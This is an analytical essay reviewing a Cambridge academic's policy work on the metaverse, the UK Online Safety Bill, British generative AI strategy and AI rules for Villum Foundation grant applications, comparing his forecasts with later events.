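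Gilbert took his definition of the metaverse from two science-fiction novels, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* and Ernest Cline's *Ready Player One*, because people in Silicon Valley were trying to build what they had read about. Oculus, the headset company that Facebook bought in 2014, had made Cline's book required reading for new staff.

One obstacle was the number of people who could be in the same virtual place at once. The computing work grows roughly with the square of the number of users, because each person's actions can affect everyone else. A hundred users make 4,950 possible pairs, while 10,000 make about 50 million. *Fortnite*, one of the most advanced online games, struggled with more than 100 players together. The best specialist software could handle 10,000, or 0.0002% of the world's internet users.

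A metaverse would also need a currency that people could spend everywhere, enforceable property rights and shared technical standards. Even avatars, the figures that represent users, did not yet have a standard. Somebody would have to govern the metaverse, and Gilbert thought control by one private company would conflict with public concern about the power of big technology firms. He didn't think DAOs would solve this, because without a central authority nobody can be held responsible, and most members could not be expected to understand the code. His objection to DAOs fits well with his custodial framework, which is meant to assign responsibility.

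Gilbert gave policymakers little specific advice in this paper, beyond asking whether the metaverse's benefits would justify the energy, metals and computing power it would need. He expected existing American and Chinese giants to lead, although President Macron had called for a "European metaverse". Only two of the 20 largest video games companies were European, and 15 of the 20 largest business software companies were American.

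Gilbert changed his emphasis two months later in *Children, competition and the metaverse* (2022). He wrote that a full metaverse was "probably decades away" and that Roblox, Unity, Epic Games and the chipmaker Nvidia were arguably better placed to dominate it than Meta. He also thought regulators should worry more about Apple, which made its own devices and controlled their app store. Roblox, in his view, needed attention sooner. It let users make games for each other, and teams of children were building many of them under managers who coordinated the work on other platforms. Reporters had found that the company largely disowned responsibility for these children's rights as workers. This closely resembles what Greene and Gilbert describe, because users had turned a flexible system into a new institution, the child-run games studio, that nobody was looking after.

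Gilbert's caution about the metaverse was right. In March 2023, with investors worried and Meta's share price down, Zuckerberg made AI his priority instead of the metaverse. Disney closed its metaverse division, and Microsoft cut the budget of its headset team. Meta kept spending. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and virtual worlds, lost $13.7bn in 2022, $17.7bn in 2024 and $19.2bn in 2025, although a growing part of that went on smart glasses. Gilbert was too hopeful about virtual offices. He had thought it plausible that companies with scattered staff would pay for them, and named Microsoft as the likely winner, but video calls remained the normal way to meet.

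His forecast about games companies is harder to judge, because no company has come to dominate a metaverse. Nvidia has become one of the world's most valuable companies, but by selling chips for AI. His prediction of separate "walled gardens", split between China and the West, has been more accurate. *A Tale of Two Metaverses* (Von Ingersleben-Seip, 2025) describes a closed Western version for consumers and a closed Chinese one for industry, both at an early stage. Even "decades away" may have been too optimistic. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) concluded that a single metaverse will probably never exist, and would be undesirable because of the resources it would use.

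### The Online Safety Bill

Anderson and Gilbert wrote their brief in October 2022, while Parliament was still debating the Bill. The Bill would give large platforms a duty of care, a legal responsibility to protect users from harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Anderson and Gilbert supported the duty but wanted to remove the Bill's power to make companies scan private messages.

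Anderson and Gilbert based their defence of the duty on the political philosopher Judith Shklar, who thought liberal societies should put avoiding cruelty ahead of promoting social goods. They argued that platforms had made it much easier for people to be cruel to each other, so platforms should have to reduce the damage. They admitted that companies would respond by removing too much, and that some people would use the reporting tools to harass opponents. But they thought the harm was bad enough to justify this, and that people banned from one platform could still post on another.

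That last point is weaker than it looks, because a local politician or a small shop can't easily take their audience with them. The standard is also vague. At a panel on the Bill, the legal commentator Graham Smith argued that Parliament should write restrictions on speech into law instead of leaving them to companies or a regulator, as Anderson reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Online Safety Bill*.

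Anderson and Gilbert answered the complaint about vagueness with an example from finance, where Gilbert had worked. Since 2006, British financial firms had had to show that they were "treating customers fairly". The phrase was imprecise, but it seemed to have made firms think harder about how they designed and sold products. The comparison is useful, though the financial regulator introduced a stricter Consumer Duty in 2023, which suggests it didn't think the older standard had done enough.

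Part of the case against scanning was the number of false alarms it would produce. People in the EU send about 10 billion text messages a day. If software wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. The 10% came from the European Commission, which seems to have meant the share of flagged messages that would be wrong, not the share of all messages. But the argument still holds, because software that wrongly flagged only one innocent message in 1,000 would raise 10 million false alarms a day, about six for every officer.

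Anderson and Gilbert also thought scanning was aimed at the wrong place. Most violence against children happens in families, and many terrorists attack a woman they know before they attack the public. Local police, teachers and social workers are better placed to notice such violence. They therefore recommended more money for local policing and social work, and legal protection for teachers who have to handle indecent images when dealing with bullying. They also wanted platforms to give users an easy way to report abuse and get illegal material removed, and the Bill to cover games companies such as Roblox.

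The Bill became law in October 2023, and Parliament followed only some of this advice. The Act covers games in which users can interact, and it requires platforms to let people report illegal content. But the government had dropped the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, which left much of the cruelty that Anderson and Gilbert had in mind outside the Act. The Act kept the scanning power, although ministers said in September 2023 that Ofcom would use it only when the technology was good enough.

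Parliament also did not follow Anderson and Gilbert's advice to limit the duty to larger companies. They had advised this because Ofcom expected to regulate only 30 to 40 companies and smaller ones might not be able to afford to comply. Ofcom now says the Act covers more than 100,000 services. Some small forums announced that they would close, as Anderson and Gilbert had feared.

Ofcom began enforcing the rules on illegal content in March 2025 and those on protecting children that July. Its early fines were small by the standards of big technology companies. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 and a pornography company, AVS Group, £1m in December. In January 2026 it opened a more important investigation into X over sexualised images of real people that users had made with the company's AI chatbot, Grok.

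## Policy work on generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or code in response to instructions. Gilbert has written about them for policymakers, company executives and a research funder. His main paper on the subject is *Generative AI*, an October 2023 policy brief written with Ann Kristin Glenster, a technology law specialist at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Glenster and Gilbert (2023) argued that the UK should try to lead the world in using the technology, and should leave building the largest models to others.

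### Building models or using them

A foundation model is a large, general AI model on which developers can build many different applications. For example, Harvey, a tool for lawyers, runs on OpenAI's models. Developers of such applications pay a small fee for each request. In 2023 British ministers wanted home-grown AI that could rival Google's Bard, and had set aside £100m for a taskforce to explore building it, according to a University of Cambridge news release.

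Glenster and Gilbert thought this was unrealistic, mainly because of the cost. One of Nvidia's AI chips cost $10,000, and training a model took thousands of them. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT cost $40m a month to run, or $480m a year, more than twice the $200m of revenue OpenAI expected for 2023. British venture capital came to $31bn in 2022, compared with $235bn in the US, and no British technology company was rich enough to make up the difference. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no large clusters of AI chips in the UK, and the government's £900m supercomputer would not be ready until 2026.

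They also doubted that winning would be worth much. Companies trained their models on largely the same public data, so it would be hard for any of them to stay ahead, and Meta had just released a powerful model, Llama 2, for other businesses to use. Application developers had lower costs, needed sums that British investors could provide, and could switch from one model to another. The UK was also already strong in financial technology, health technology and cybersecurity.

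This was about half right. Models did get cheaper. OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (units of text) with GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 with the better GPT-4o by August 2024. But the companies that made them became far more valuable. OpenAI was worth about $28bn when Glenster and Gilbert were writing and $500bn two years later. France also did better than their argument suggests. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, raised €105m before it had a product, and investors valued it at €11.7bn in September 2025. It was still far smaller than OpenAI, but it was a serious model company funded mostly by private investors.

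Glenster and Gilbert expected the largest economic gains to come from changes in how people work, as happened with the assembly line. Their best example was software. Ankur Shah, an entrepreneur who had trained as a barrister, told them he could now build features in an afternoon that used to take months and cost tens of thousands of pounds. He admired a travel site for cats that a designer with no formal training in programming had made for $140.

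They were careful not to promise too much. They noted that fifteen years of digital innovation had not visibly improved British productivity, and that Google search data, which Gilbert had used before, suggested people mostly used ChatGPT for homework and job applications. But they repeated a claim from GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, that AI helped programmers write code up to 55% faster. Gilbert was more sceptical later. In *Generative AI in Grant Applications*, Wooding and Gilbert (2025) called such claims self-serving and added an academic estimate of 26%.

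To spread generative AI, Glenster and Gilbert proposed tax credits for any business that used it, and a more generous version of the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives tax relief to people who invest in very young companies. They wanted ministers to press the big cloud companies to put AI chips in the UK, so that bodies like the NHS could use AI without sending sensitive data abroad. They also suggested changes to school and university courses, and prizes for employees who found good uses for AI. The prizes addressed the problem that some workers were using ChatGPT secretly and keeping the time they saved.

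The tax credit is the weakest of these ideas. Glenster and Gilbert point out that only a minority of firms make good use of the digital tools they already have, and that the gap between these firms and the rest is growing. The firms in this minority are also the most likely to claim the credit, often for things they would have done anyway. Training and advice would help the other firms more.

Gilbert had a commercial interest in adoption too. He and Shah wrote *Generative AI: An Executive Guide* (Gilbert and Shah, 2023), a $249 e-book that introduces senior managers to the market, risks and uses of large language models in 84 slides. Product Hunt's *Generative AI* (2023) dates the e-book's launch to 11 October, five days before the brief came out. The brief discloses that Gilbert was involved in Shah's project to review insurance products with AI, but its author note doesn't mention the e-book.

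### The case for a British model

The best argument for a national model is control. Whoever owns the model decides what it costs, who may use it and which uses to block, and a foreign government can pressure the owner. Shearer and Davies warn in the political journal *Renewal* that the big technology firms are gaining significant control over the technological future. A country that builds only applications also sends part of the revenue from every sale abroad, and may lose the engineers who understand the underlying systems.

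Glenster and Gilbert make some of this case themselves. They expected a few model companies to dominate and then raise their prices, and they warned in an appendix that such companies could become gatekeepers. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that competition would make models cheap, and being able to switch suppliers helps only while there are several good ones.

A freely available model like Llama 2 is a partial answer. A British hospital could run one on machines in Britain, and no foreign company could switch it off. But Britain would need somebody else to keep releasing new versions, and training its own would cost more than it seemed willing to pay. A national model therefore makes more sense as insurance than as a way to raise productivity, and ministers would need to decide how much that insurance is worth.

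Glenster and Gilbert suggested larger subsidies for strategically important work, such as chips and defence, and described two broad strategies without choosing between them. The first was "AI nationalism", a term from the investor Ian Hogarth, who by then was running the government's taskforce. It could mean buying British chips for public supercomputers and challenging foreign takeovers of British AI companies. The second was an open approach, which would use tax breaks and easier visas to attract foreign founders and would not challenge foreign takeovers.

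### What British governments did next

Governments have since followed more of the advice on computing and skills than of the advice on law. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests companies' models and never produced a rival to Bard.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 first shelved £1.3bn of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It changed course in January 2025 with a plan to expand public computing for AI twentyfold by 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* praised three parts of the government's programme: more computing power for researchers, "AI Growth Zones" where developers can build data centres more easily, and a team to develop "sovereign" AI. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, and Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI research, opened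 in Bristol the next month.

They also promised the sovereign AI team up to £500m. That is a lot for a start-up fund but very little for a company trying to catch OpenAI, which had raised $11.3bn by 2023. The money is better suited to backing British firms in niches, which is close to what Glenster and Gilbert recommended.

Private companies began to fill the gap in computing. Microsoft said in September 2025 that it would spend $30bn in the UK by 2028, partly on a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. The government and a group of technology companies had already promised to train 7.5 million workers to use AI. The nationalist ideas about chips and takeovers made no progress. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and in 2024 SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore, the British chip designer that Glenster and Gilbert had named as a possible supplier.

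Ten days after the brief appeared, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the UK would not rush to regulate AI. Labour promised legislation in 2024, but only for companies developing the most powerful models, and had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Even the promised legislation would have done little about Glenster and Gilbert's main concern, which was how ordinary organisations use AI.

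### Regulation and trust

Glenster and Gilbert wanted an AI bill because they thought people would not adopt a technology they didn't trust. In 2023 the government had asked existing regulators to apply five principles that were not legally binding: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. Glenster and Gilbert called the principles "so vague as to be nearly vacuous" and saw little reason for a business to follow them unless doing so gave it an advantage over competitors.

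Glenster and Gilbert wanted laws across many sectors to divide responsibility for AI systems between developers and the companies that use them. For example, if a company buys a system to sort job applications and it turns out to discriminate, the company may not be able to inspect the model, and the developer may not know how the company is using it. A law could settle which of them has to test for bias and who pays if something goes wrong. Glenster and Gilbert also wanted a central AI office to coordinate the regulators. According to a government review, there were more than ten for digital technology alone. Until Parliament acted, they recommended voluntary technical standards and more support for regulators.

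Trust seems to matter more to organisations than to individuals. ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than TikTok had, even though there was no AI law to reassure them. But many employers had banned it because they feared leaks of data or intellectual property, and clear rules could change their minds. Gilbert made this argument about organisations in ai@cam's interview *How do we regulate to ensure the development of AI for societal benefit?* (2023). He said that legal uncertainty might keep established businesses and public bodies from using tools that would make them more productive.

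The brief is less clear about what the law should prohibit. It recommends forbidding "high-risk" uses, such as some in critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this is stricter than the EU's AI Act, which bans uses with "unacceptable" risks but allows high-risk ones under supervision. A ban could prevent reasonable uses, such as an electricity company using AI to help predict faults. The brief also warns that detailed rules date quickly and broad ones can be meaningless. A year earlier, Gilbert and Ross Anderson had praised a vague standard, the financial regulator's "treating customers fairly", but that one was binding.

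In the interview Gilbert put much of the responsibility for ethical AI on the companies that develop it. He said strong regulation was vital, that society had to consider how to hold such powerful companies to account, and that the companies needed a culture of responsibility. He also raised the safety risks of open-source models, which policymakers often favour because they increase competition. The brief reports that people have used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make child sexual abuse material, and that anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can get around its safeguards. Open models are a hard case for the custodial theory Gilbert developed with Amanda Greene, because a company that has released a model can't take it back.

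Gilbert has published very little on catastrophic risk. The brief acknowledges the debate about whether a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity's existence but takes no position on it, partly because the government's taskforce was already working on AI safety. In 2020 Gilbert and Peter Williamson concluded that technology executives gave superintelligence too much attention compared with fairness, but that was a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of the danger.

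### Rules for grant applications

Gilbert's next project dealt with the same questions of trust and responsibility in a much smaller setting. The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity that funds scientific and technical research, wanted to know how generative AI was changing grant applications. In the foundation's *A new report invites foundations and academia to reflect on the use of AI*, its chief scientific officer said researchers were asking funders and universities to address the technology. The foundation brought in Gilbert and Steven Wooding, a Cambridge researcher who studies how research works, and published their white paper in March 2025.

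The researchers held grants from Villum Experiment, a programme for unusual ideas that challenge accepted thinking. Its reviewers don't know who wrote an application, and each can back one exceptional proposal with a decisive vote. Before a workshop in October 2024, the organisers surveyed the 101 people they had invited, and 88 replied. Thirty had used generative AI in a grant application, 21 of them for suggestions on phrasing and 11 to check grammar. Others had used it to write a first draft, translate an abstract or think up an acronym. The figure of 30 is probably out of date. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Scientific Research* (Guellec and Vincent-Lancrin, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers in which more than half already used AI, though that survey covered any kind of work, not just grant applications.

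Almost 100 researchers came to the workshop. Gilbert and Wooding opened with a half-hour talk on the technology's promise and problems. The researchers then sat in groups of seven or eight, and each had seven minutes to write down four good things and four bad things about using AI in applications. They liked it most for improving their writing, summarising literature and acting as a sparring partner for ideas. Their main worry was that it makes things up. Some feared that applicants would lose their voice or forget how to write, and the groups disagreed about whether AI would save any time once someone had checked its output.

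The group at each table turned its notes into three to five rules. It then used an AI model to reword them, suggest additions and criticise them from viewpoints such as data ethics. Finally, everyone received three green stars and one red star to stick on other groups' rules.

| Proposed rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants are fully responsible for the content, with or without AI | 20 | – |
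| Applicants must check every reference and statement that AI produces | 14 | – |
| Forms should have tick-boxes for disclosing the use of AI | 13 | 0 |
| Applicants must name the AI tool and what they used it for | 9 | – |
| The main intellectual contribution must come from the applicant | 7 | 1 |
| Schools, universities and Villum should all have the same rules | 4 | 7 |
| There should be no specific policy on AI | 3 | 5 |
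| Applicants must not use AI to write the first draft | 0 | 11 |

(A dash means that Wooding and Gilbert list no votes against.)

The 11 votes against a ban on AI first drafts are striking because each person had only one red star. The totals are otherwise hard to compare because several tables wrote nearly the same rule, so supporters of one idea could split their votes between posters.

Wooding and Gilbert combined the results into a draft policy with five points:

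- Applicants are fully responsible for their applications, must know the weaknesses of the tools they use, and must check all content and references.
- Funders encourage them to use AI to improve their language and to review the logic of the application.
- They can use AI to brainstorm.
- They can use it to explore literature they have already found.
- They must disclose which tools they used and for what kinds of task, and application forms should provide tick-boxes for this.

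The policy is sensible and short, but it leaves out the rule that the main intellectual contribution must come from the applicant. That rule got seven green stars, the same number as each of the two most popular rules on improving language, and no rule on brainstorming or literature got more. The researchers seem to have objected to a ban on AI drafts but still wanted the ideas to be the applicant's own. A funder that adopts the policy should probably restore the rule.

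Disclosure also depends on honesty, and an applicant who suspects that ticking the box will count against them has a reason to leave it blank. Participants at one table proposed promising applicants that using AI would not affect the assessment, but the proposal won only two votes, and Wooding and Gilbert did not include it.

The method has other limits. Every participant held a Villum grant, so the policy reflects the views of successful applicants but not of rejected applicants or reviewers. Participants wrote their lists minutes into the session, just after hearing Gilbert and Wooding explain the subject, which may have influenced what they wrote. AI also changed some of the rules before the vote. Participants at one table wrote "You are responsible for content". The AI version made researchers responsible for the "accuracy, integrity and inclusivity" of AI-generated content, which is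 narrower in one way and broader in another. It got 15 votes, but nobody can tell how many were for the table's idea and how many were for the AI's additions.

Wooding and Gilbert followed their own rule on disclosure by stating that Google's Gemini wrote the first draft of their conclusion and that another AI tool made two of the images.

### Whether AI can be original

Some of the researchers doubted in 2024 that AI would produce original ideas, and worried that it would make everyone's ideas more alike. This matters to a programme that funds unusual ideas. An experiment published in March 2025, *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, supported them. An AI model acted as a scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory and made only incremental discoveries. Wooding and Gilbert have since written a second report for Villum, *Generative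 AI and Scientific Creativity* (2026), which the Bennett School of Public Policy lists among Gilbert's key publications.

In mathematics, the doubt ended when AI helped settle questions that experts had failed to answer for years, which makes the answers original by any ordinary standard. In November 2026, a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. That month an AI system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In December an internal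 OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A Villum applicant has a somewhat different task. Mathematicians had already posed these problems, and they can check a proof line by line. The applicant has to think of a question that others have missed, and may need years in a laboratory to find out whether it was a good one. The results in mathematics are weaker evidence about that kind of originality.

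The fear that ideas will become more alike may even grow as the models improve. If 100 applicants ask the same model for a bold proposal, each may get a better idea than they would have had alone, while the reviewers receive 100 similar applications. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a paper that grew out of an academic workshop in Italy, describes the general problem as one of individual benefits and collective risks. The tick-boxes that won 13 votes would have included a question about AI's role in generating ideas, and a funder that kept it could at least find out whether ideas were becoming more alike.
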